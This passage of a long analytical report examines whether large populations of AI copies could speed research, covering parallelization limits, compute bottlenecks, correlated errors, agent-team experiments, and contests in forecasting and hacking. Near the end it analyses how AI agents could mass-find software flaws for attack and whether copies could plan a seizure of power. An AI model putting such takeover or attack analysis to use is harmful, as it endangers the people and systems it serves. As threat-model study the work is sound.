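Some research steps cannot start until others finish. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain the limits of computers with many processors, gives the cost of this. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a share *f* of the work can go *S* times as fast, the whole job goes

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

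times as fast. Suppose that 5% of a project must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among workers. Twenty workers finish about 10 times as fast as one, a thousand finish 19.6 times as fast, and a million still finish less than 20 times as fast.

Faster copies can get past this limit if the sequential part is thinking. On Dean's hardware, 1,000 copies at 30 times normal speed would finish such a project about 590 times as fast as one ordinary copy, while 440,000 ordinary copies would finish it 20 times as fast. If the sequential part is a clinical trial or the growth of a crop, neither population can shorten it by thinking. Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed procedure, but researchers may find one with fewer sequential steps. Duraisamy acknowledges that the calculation is too simple because it assumes the bottlenecks do not change.

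In AI research, the longest sequential step is often training, which can take months for a leading model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. For that to happen, the length of the rounds would have to shrink toward zero. Ord thinks a minimum time per round is particularly likely. Progress would then accelerate as AI replaced people in the process, and settle into very fast exponential growth, which could still be enough for a decisive advantage. If each round took a month and doubled the quality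 of the software, the software would be 4,096 times as good after a year.

### The means to divide the work

Even work that can be done in any order has to be divided among the people doing it. Two research teams that write the same paper produce no more knowledge than one, whereas two identical factories make twice as many robots as one. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He objects that, under the standard equation, progress can be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers.

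Trammell's example is a factory where robots build robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and proposes that effective research is the smaller of two quantities:

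- the raw research effort available
- the amount of effort that current tools can divide, coordinate and recombine

This rule can limit the gains from adding researchers much more than a low λ does. If current tools can coordinate at most 10,000 researchers, another million add nothing until the tools improve. In the standard equation with a λ of 0.5, the same million would make progress about ten times as fast. Trammell's companion paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, works out the consequences for growth.

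Trammell argues that a developer cannot avoid the problem by trying everything at once, however many chips it has. A model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter can take only two values. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. So researchers have to choose what to try, and their choices improve as they learn from earlier results.

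What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the ceiling never matters and the conclusions of the standard model hold.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, progress still accelerates, though less quickly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, AI research makes growth faster but does not make it keep accelerating.

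The ceiling may need to rise only moderately fast. If it replaces *R* in the standard equation and Eth and Davidson's *r* is 2, progress keeps accelerating as long as each doubling of software quality lets at least 41% more researchers work together usefully. If *r* is 1.1, the ceiling must rise by at least 88% with each doubling.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of dividing their work. AI could reverse this, because the number of researchers could grow far faster than it ever has. AI could also raise the ceiling in one large jump, since new copies need no education and can start with the same knowledge, code and records of experiments as the old ones. But a population that kept growing would eventually reach the higher ceiling.

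Trammell also gives reasons to expect faster progress that do not depend on the number of AI researchers. Each copy could become a better researcher much faster than a person can. Copies would presumably not leave to found rival companies and take what they know with them. Developers might eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams, but copies of one model are currently less varied, and their shared biases remove much of the benefit of having many of them. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

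Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, so the argument makes an acceleration less certain but doesn't rule it out. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same problem for a fixed time and finding the point at which more agents mostly repeat each other's work. One candidate problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor. Trammell also suggests studying the contest's history. If past improvements work independently, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if each works only on top of the last, they probably had to come one after another.

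### Tasks that still need people

The models so far assume that AI can do all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers what happens while some tasks still need people. He objects that in the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

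Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which somebody must do. AI can do a share α of them. With *L* human researchers and an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, the most research that any number of AI copies can make possible is equivalent to

*L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

human researchers. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times the human workforce. The first factor of ten comes from people, who all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and do ten times as much of it. The second comes from the abundance of everything else, which partly makes up for the scarcity of human work.

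The same model shows how quickly additional copies lose their value. With σ at 0.5 and each copy as productive as a person on the tasks it can do, research capacity as a multiple of the human workforce is:

| AI copies per human researcher | 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| 1 million | 4.0 | 100 | 9,903 |
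| Unlimited | 4.0 | 100 | 10,000 |

With 90% of tasks automated, going from 1,000 copies per person to a million adds only about 8% to research capacity. Teaching the copies to do nine-tenths of the remaining human tasks raises the limit on that capacity a hundredfold. Duplicated work reduces the effect on progress. If λ, the exponent that accounts for duplication, is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research capacity makes progress ten times as fast.

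In Tadepalli's model, an acceleration therefore requires AI to improve in two ways. AI has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough, or people hold research back. It also has to get cheaper to run fast enough, because doing more tasks with the same number of copies leaves fewer copies for each task. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, comparable to *r*, and both must be above 1.

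To estimate the first return, he uses METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of this progress that came from more computing power, he gets a return of 3.45. For the second, he estimates that the compute needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

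When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration. The estimate of how work divides among tasks of different lengths comes from only 96 tasks, and estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper to run differ by a factor of ten. He is more confident that the return to efficiency is the lower of the two, as it was in 80% of the simulations. On these figures, the number of AI researchers may limit progress more than the tasks they cannot do, at least while hardware is fixed. The model never reaches full automation, so it does not cover what happens once people are no longer needed.

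Similar limits apply outside AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on any field, from cancer drugs to software, depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining bottlenecks slow progress. A large AI population would help less in a field where people must wait for patients to respond to a drug than in one where AI copies can test their ideas on a computer.

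### Scarce compute for experiments

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute their experiments need. If researchers and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, a growing AI population on fixed hardware soon runs out of useful work.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. They collected data from 2014 to 2024 on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. If companies buy much more computing power per researcher when it gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably good substitutes.

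The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute depends on how compute is measured. It was 2.58 for raw compute, which would let extra researchers make up for a shortage of chips. It was −0.10 when compute was measured by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers add nothing without more experiments.

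The second way of counting matters because the largest models have grown so much. A hundred times as much compute allows no more full-scale experiments if each model also takes a hundred times as much compute to train. Whitfill and Wu somewhat favor this way of counting, but they don't rely on it heavily because their data cover only four companies and they had to assume a constant ratio of spending on research compute to spending on training.

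Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, and small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large workforce could also check each experiment for bugs before running it, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. These methods are plausible, but most of them depend on judgment as well as on the amount of labor. Even a million AI researchers would waste compute if they could not tell which small experiments predict the results of large ones.

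### Better experiments instead of more researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured the value of this judgment by giving AI models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

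The measure is the compute a model needs to match a given score. A researcher who reaches an expert's result in 20 hours of chip time instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed the equivalent of about 17 hours where the best expert needed 40. Including chip time and salaries, each attempt cost $282 for Claude and $9,123 for the experts.

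The gain came from what a single AI researcher chose to do next, not from a larger team. With a λ of 0.5, a developer would need about five times as many researchers and five times the hardware for their experiments to make progress 2.3 times as fast by numbers alone. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra time lets a researcher learn from one result before planning the next experiment, whereas extra chips only let more experiments run in parallel. Better choices therefore shorten the sequential part of research, which more copies cannot do.

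Jaffe and Sherburn also made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more, and the efficiency gain was not statistically clear. The model began to write down numerical predictions and decide in advance when to abandon an experiment. A population with many chips for thinking but few for experiments may do better to use its thinking chips this way than to run more copies.

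The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the compute they used, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, its estimate of the chance that better choice of experiments alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this illustration a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

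Each problem also came with a quick and reliable way to score a solution, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, and rarely repeated an experiment to check.

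None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either, so this may have more to do with 40-hour problems than with AI. The results leave open whether the skill the AI showed on these problems would produce the kind of discovery that gives one side a decisive advantage.

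TasteVal also gave the models their problems, while a research population would have to choose its own. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice by giving six models the literature up to 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models fell well short of human research communities in both the work they cited and the ideas they proposed. A proposal that nobody followed up may still have been good, so the test measures agreement with scientists better than it measures the value of an idea. But if a million copies of a model make the same poor choice of problem, their numbers only speed up work on that problem.

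## Experiments on teams of AI agents

The simplest way to use more copies of an AI model is to give them all the same task and keep a result that works. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts include at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 99.5%. The extra attempts are useful only if a person or a program can tell which succeeded.

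### Repeated attempts with a checker

When the success rate per attempt, *p*, is small, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, so numbers and quality count equally, as under the linear law. To match a model that succeeds 90% of the time on its first attempt, a model with a 10% success rate needs 22 attempts and one with a 1% rate needs 230, while no number of attempts is enough for a model that can never solve the problem.

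The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose a model solves half of all problems 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is still 10%, but it solves only half of the problems even with 50 attempts at each.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts improved AI models' results. One benchmark they used was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with automatic tests that show whether a fix works. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43%.

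Five attempts at each bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 30% of the bugs, though they would have fixed 58% if all the bugs had been equally hard for the model. The five attempts still fixed more bugs for less money than one attempt with a better model. They cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt at each bug cost $39 with GPT-4o, which fixed 24%, and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fixed 27%.

A much weaker model, with 2 billion parameters, also gained from repeated attempts. It solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from another family solved none of these problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues also compared a small and a large model of the same family on a fixed compute budget. The small model, which made more attempts, solved more problems on three of four tests, but the large one was almost always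 better at the programming contests.

Schaeffer and colleagues later explained why progress slows in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The chance of failing any particular problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems falls much more slowly because a few very hard ones remain. Yue and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that a common method of training models to reason improved their first attempts but made their answers less varied. With enough attempts, the models without this training solved more problems. Some ways of improving quality may therefore reduce the benefit of numbers.

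### Imperfect checkers and votes

A checker that makes mistakes sets a limit that no number of attempts can raise. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Making more attempts doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right 10% of the time, an accepted answer has a 92% chance of being right. If the model is right 0.1% of the time, the chance is 9%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found such a limit on programming problems in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, and some weak models could not match a strong model's first-attempt accuracy however many times they tried.

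Without a checker, the copies can vote. On a question with two possible answers, if each of 101 copies is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as each wrong answer gets fewer.

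Brown and colleagues found that adding more attempts soon stopped improving the answers chosen by majority vote. On a set of mathematics problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the share they got right rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a good selection method should reject. Most of the others were too rare to win a vote.

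### Error correlation

Copies can also average their answers, for example when they estimate how long a project will take. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between copies but not the errors they share. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. An average of *n* copies is as accurate as an average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

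independent copies. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ:

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a million copies' answers is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones, and it still has 45% of the typical error of a single copy. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first hundred copies.

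Different models make many of the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. In one large set of test results, they did so 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The 60% rate shows that the errors are far from independent, but it is not the same measure as ρ, so it can't be used directly in the formula.

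The overlap in mistakes was larger between models that had the same developer or the same basic design. It was also larger between accurate models, so models seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. A population that mixes several leading models may therefore be less varied than the number of models suggests. Using one model to check another has a similar weakness, since the checker may accept mistakes it would have made itself.

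A mix of different models can be worth more than a much larger number of copies of one model. Suppose the error correlation is 0.5 between copies of the same model and 0.2 between different models. A million copies of one model are then worth about two models with independent errors, while five different models are worth about 2.8.

### Teams with a fixed amount of compute

Agents that divide a task, instead of all attempting the whole of it, have to coordinate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all, they tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. There were four kinds of team:

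- In independent teams, each agent worked alone, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them.
- In centralized teams, one agent divided up the work and checked the results.
- In decentralized teams, the agents discussed their answers with each other and tried to agree.
- Hybrid teams had a manager and also let the other agents talk to each other.

The results ranged from a large gain to a large loss:

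| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative. For example, the best teams raised success in financial analysis from 35% to 63%. The average change across all tasks and team structures was −0.3%.

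Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read a company's official filings while others look at the news and at its operations, and a manager can then combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used compute that a single agent would have spent on the task.

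Each team had the same total compute as the single agent, so every extra member left less compute for the others. This is a fair test for a developer who has to divide a fixed number of chips. It underestimates how well a population would perform if it grew by adding chips, because the new agents would not take compute from the old ones.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work an error causes as it passes through a team. Their estimates, relative to a single agent, were 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. But independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (on 63% of tasks, compared with 53%), and centralized teams failed about as often as single agents.

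A manager reduced some mistakes and introduced others. Single agents forgot or ignored something they had learned in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralized teams. Coordination failures, such as two agents misunderstanding who should do what, occurred in 2% of cases in centralized teams and 12% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

Teams tended to help only on tasks where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. This was the study's most robust result, holding in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the software and administration tests. It suggests that teams help less on any given task as models improve. The models in the study are now about a year old, so a single current agent may exceed 45% on several of these tasks, and teams may now be more useful on harder ones.

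On web research, the quality of the workers mattered more than the quality of the manager. Centralized teams with strong workers and a weak manager did better than teams with weak workers and a strong manager, for all three companies' models. If this holds more widely, one very capable copy cannot make up for a large workforce of weak ones.

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. Teams using the weaker model performed best with seven agents. With the stronger model, decentralized teams performed best with fewer, and centralized teams gained little beyond five. Nine agents are far too few to show what a million would do, but large software projects have since used many more.

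### A compiler by 16 agents

In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* on giving 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The project cost just under $20,000.

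The agents had no manager and did not send each other messages. Each claimed a task by creating a small file, and if two tried to claim the same task, the system made the second choose another. This worked well at first because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could pick a different one.

Compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, and the team got stuck on it. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, a compiler that was known to work. In each trial, GCC compiled most of the kernel and the agents' compiler handled a random selection of the files. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in those files. This let different agents look for different bugs.

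The number of agents who can usefully work on a task therefore depends partly on how someone sets it up. GCC was the kind of tool that Trammell expects to limit large research populations. But a person thought of using it, and could do so only because other people had already written a good compiler. A team working on something entirely new would have no such reference.

A better model also probably made more difference than a larger team would have. When Carlini tried the same project with earlier models, the first Claude 4 Opus models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but could not compile any large real project. Even with Opus 4.6, new features often broke old ones, and the compiled programs ran more slowly than those from GCC with all optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults and concluded that the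 project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code. According to Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner likened it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce. It was remarkable that AI agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks, but C compilers are well understood and there are excellent tests for them.

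### A browser by hundreds of agents

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran far larger teams. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the first design failed. All agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what the others were doing. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

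With no locks and nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then gave them different roles. Planners studied the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue.

With this design, hundreds of agents worked on one project at the same time and rarely made conflicting changes. In about a week, they wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview, puts the number of agents in the thousands. Cursor also tried adding an agent to check quality and combine the others' work, but removed it because it held up too much work.

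Running many agents used a lot of tokens. Carlini's agents read and wrote about 2.1 billion tokens, or 21,000 for each line of the finished compiler. Lin reports that Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens on their browser, or roughly a million or more per line. A browser is harder to build than a compiler, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the larger team. Neither Carlini nor Lin reports how far a smaller team using the same model would have got.

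### Coordination costs in human and AI teams

Human programmers have a well-known version of this problem. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now called Brooks's law. Experienced staff have to stop working to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Among *n* people there are

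*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

possible links. A team of 16 has 120 of them, and a team of 10,000 has about 50 million.

New AI copies don't need colleagues to train them, but they need to find out what has already happened. Each of Carlini's sessions began with no memory of earlier ones, and agents spent a lot of time reading notes and code before they could start work. Over the whole project, they read about 14 tokens for every token they wrote.

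In the Google study, the number of turns a team took rose with roughly the 1.7th power of its size, so doubling a team multiplied the turns by about 3.3. The turns would have only doubled if larger teams had needed no extra coordination per agent, and would have quadrupled if they had grown as fast as Brooks's count of links. By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns for work that one agent does in seven. But the formula comes from averages for very small teams, and Cursor's experience suggests that it does not hold for every way of organizing larger ones.

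*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested Brooks's idea directly on teams of agents that developed applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell until the team reached around eight agents, then rose, so doubling the team beyond that size more than doubled its total token use. These results cover token use rather than speed or quality, so a larger team might still be worthwhile for an urgent project.

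Cursor and Carlini avoided most of this overhead by removing the links between agents. If every ten workers have one manager, every ten managers have a manager of their own, and so on, then 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers and only 11,110 links. Managers make up 10% of such a population however large it gets.

A hierarchy loses information. In a hierarchy with three levels of managers, a worker's discovery reaches the top only if the manager at each level recognizes that it matters and passes it on. If each manager does so 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of important discoveries reach the top. If the managers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, some kinds of discovery may never get there.

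### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest reported team worked on mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and researchers had wondered for decades whether they can break down (Conover, 2026, *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, and a version of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

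According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent running nonstop. The claimed solution is the clearest sign so far that a very large team of agents can solve an exceptionally hard problem together.

The result does not show how much the team's size contributed. A thousand agents might have found the same proof in the same time, or most of the 10,000 might have explored approaches that failed while a few found one that worked. The model was also new and unusually strong. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give the problem to smaller teams using the same model and to an equally large team using an older one.

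### One agent on each of 4,000 problems

A month later, OpenAI released results from a run that needed almost no coordination. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics, and the model produced 722 papers with results on 372 of the problems, or about 9%.

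Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. The results covered 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI ranked as most important. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average cost of a result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues estimate this cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 and conclude that OpenAI cannot have used teams of 10,000 agents on each problem. If failed attempts cost about the same, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

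This kind of work scales almost perfectly with the number of agents, because an agent working on a geometry problem needs no information from one working on number theory. With enough hardware, 4,000 agents could work on 4,000 problems at once and finish in about the time the slowest agent takes. Twice as many agents could attempt twice as many problems, as long as there were enough problems worth attempting.

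More attempts at the *same* problems might help much less. If the model had a 9% chance of solving each problem, ten attempts at each would solve about 62% of them. If it could always solve 372 of the problems and never the rest, the extra attempts would add nothing. The real figure is probably between these extremes, as it was for the software bugs that DeepSeek's model tried to fix. A better model could solve problems that no number of copies of this one could.

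Some of the most important results did depend on others. The model's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any procedure can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, uses two other new results from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite a major result about the distribution of prime numbers. That result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute. Separate agents can find many results quickly, but somebody has to notice when one result can build on another.

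The results were also checked less completely than one might expect from the number of papers. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a full proof in Lean, which a computer can check with little computation. Human mathematicians had to read the papers to check the rest, and the number of mathematicians does not grow with the number of agents. Translating proofs into Lean faster would remove much of this limit in mathematics, but most fields have no equivalent of Lean.

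### Where numbers can replace quality

In these experiments, larger numbers made up for lower quality best when the work divided into separate pieces, success was easy to check and each agent had at least a small chance of succeeding. Several tasks that would matter in a conflict meet these conditions. For example, agents looking for software flaws can each examine a different program, and an attack that works on a test copy of the program proves that the flaw is real. An attacker could therefore use many mediocre agents instead of a few good ones, except to find flaws that mediocre agents can never find.

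A software repair is harder to check than an attack, because the repair must also leave everything else working. Carlini's agents often failed to do this. Defenders with good automatic tests would benefit from large numbers of agents almost as much as attackers do, while those with old and poorly tested systems would need better agents or human reviewers.

A plan to seize power meets none of these conditions well. Its steps depend on each other, and the planners cannot test it safely. If a million copies of one model voted to go ahead, their agreement would be little better evidence than that of a few copies, because they would probably overlook the same weakness. For a decision like this, a side would gain more from a better planner or a few advisers with different blind spots than from more copies.

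## AI agents in use: contests with people and common action among copies

AI agents have competed with people at forecasting, hacking and persuasion. In each case the agents worked for whoever entered or deployed them, so the results are evidence of how well agents do against people but don't settle whether a large population of agents would act together.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. A bot is a program that searches the news, prompts a language model for predictions (often several times), and combines the answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

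The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. If the bots gave the right answer a probability of 50%, a 20-point lead for the professionals means they gave it 61%, and a 0.26-point lead means they gave it 50.1%.

Both teams had ten members throughout, so the improvement came from better bots, not more of them. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus also ran two versions of each of eight models with the same instructions, and the version that reasoned for longer scored higher in all eight pairs.

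Large teams of bots did worse than small ones. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. In the spring, the best bot alone lost by about 4.5 points and teams of two to ten bots lost by about 2, but teams of 30 or more fell further behind. Metaculus uses the middle prediction on yes-or-no questions, so many mediocre bots can outweigh a few good ones. These figures show the effect of adding weaker forecasters. Adding copies of the best bot would not hurt the team in this way, but it would soon stop helping because the copies' errors are correlated.

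The best individual forecasters were still people. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer's individual ranking, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds that, on another benchmark, AI is about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction.

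The number of forecasters would matter more in a contest with thousands of questions. The spring contest gave the professionals three days for each question and the bots 90 minutes. A government that needed 10,000 forecasts within a day could get them from bots at about the standard they reached in that contest, but there are not enough professional forecasters to supply them.

### Hacking

In capture-the-flag contests, teams break into deliberately flawed systems to find hidden pieces of text. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, arranged for AI teams to enter two of these contests in 2025. In one with about 400 teams, the best AI team finished in the top 5%, and four of the seven AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges. In the other, with about 8,000 teams, the best AI team finished in the top 10%.

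More agents could have raised the AI teams' scores only slightly in the smaller contest, since only one challenge was left to solve. Extra agents might have helped the teams finish sooner by working on all the challenges at once. In the larger contest, some human teams solved problems that no AI team did, and more agents would have closed that gap only if they had some chance of solving those problems. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so these rankings are weak evidence of how current agents would place.

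Rankings that reward volume suit AI better. Later in 2025, an AI system from the security company XBOW reached first place in the United States on HackerOne, a service through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software, after filing about 1,060 reports. Hackers gain reputation there by reporting valid flaws in many programs, so a system that can search hundreds at once has a large advantage even if the best humans find subtler flaws. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so a much larger population of agents would have needed more reviewers or a reliable automatic check.

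### Persuasion

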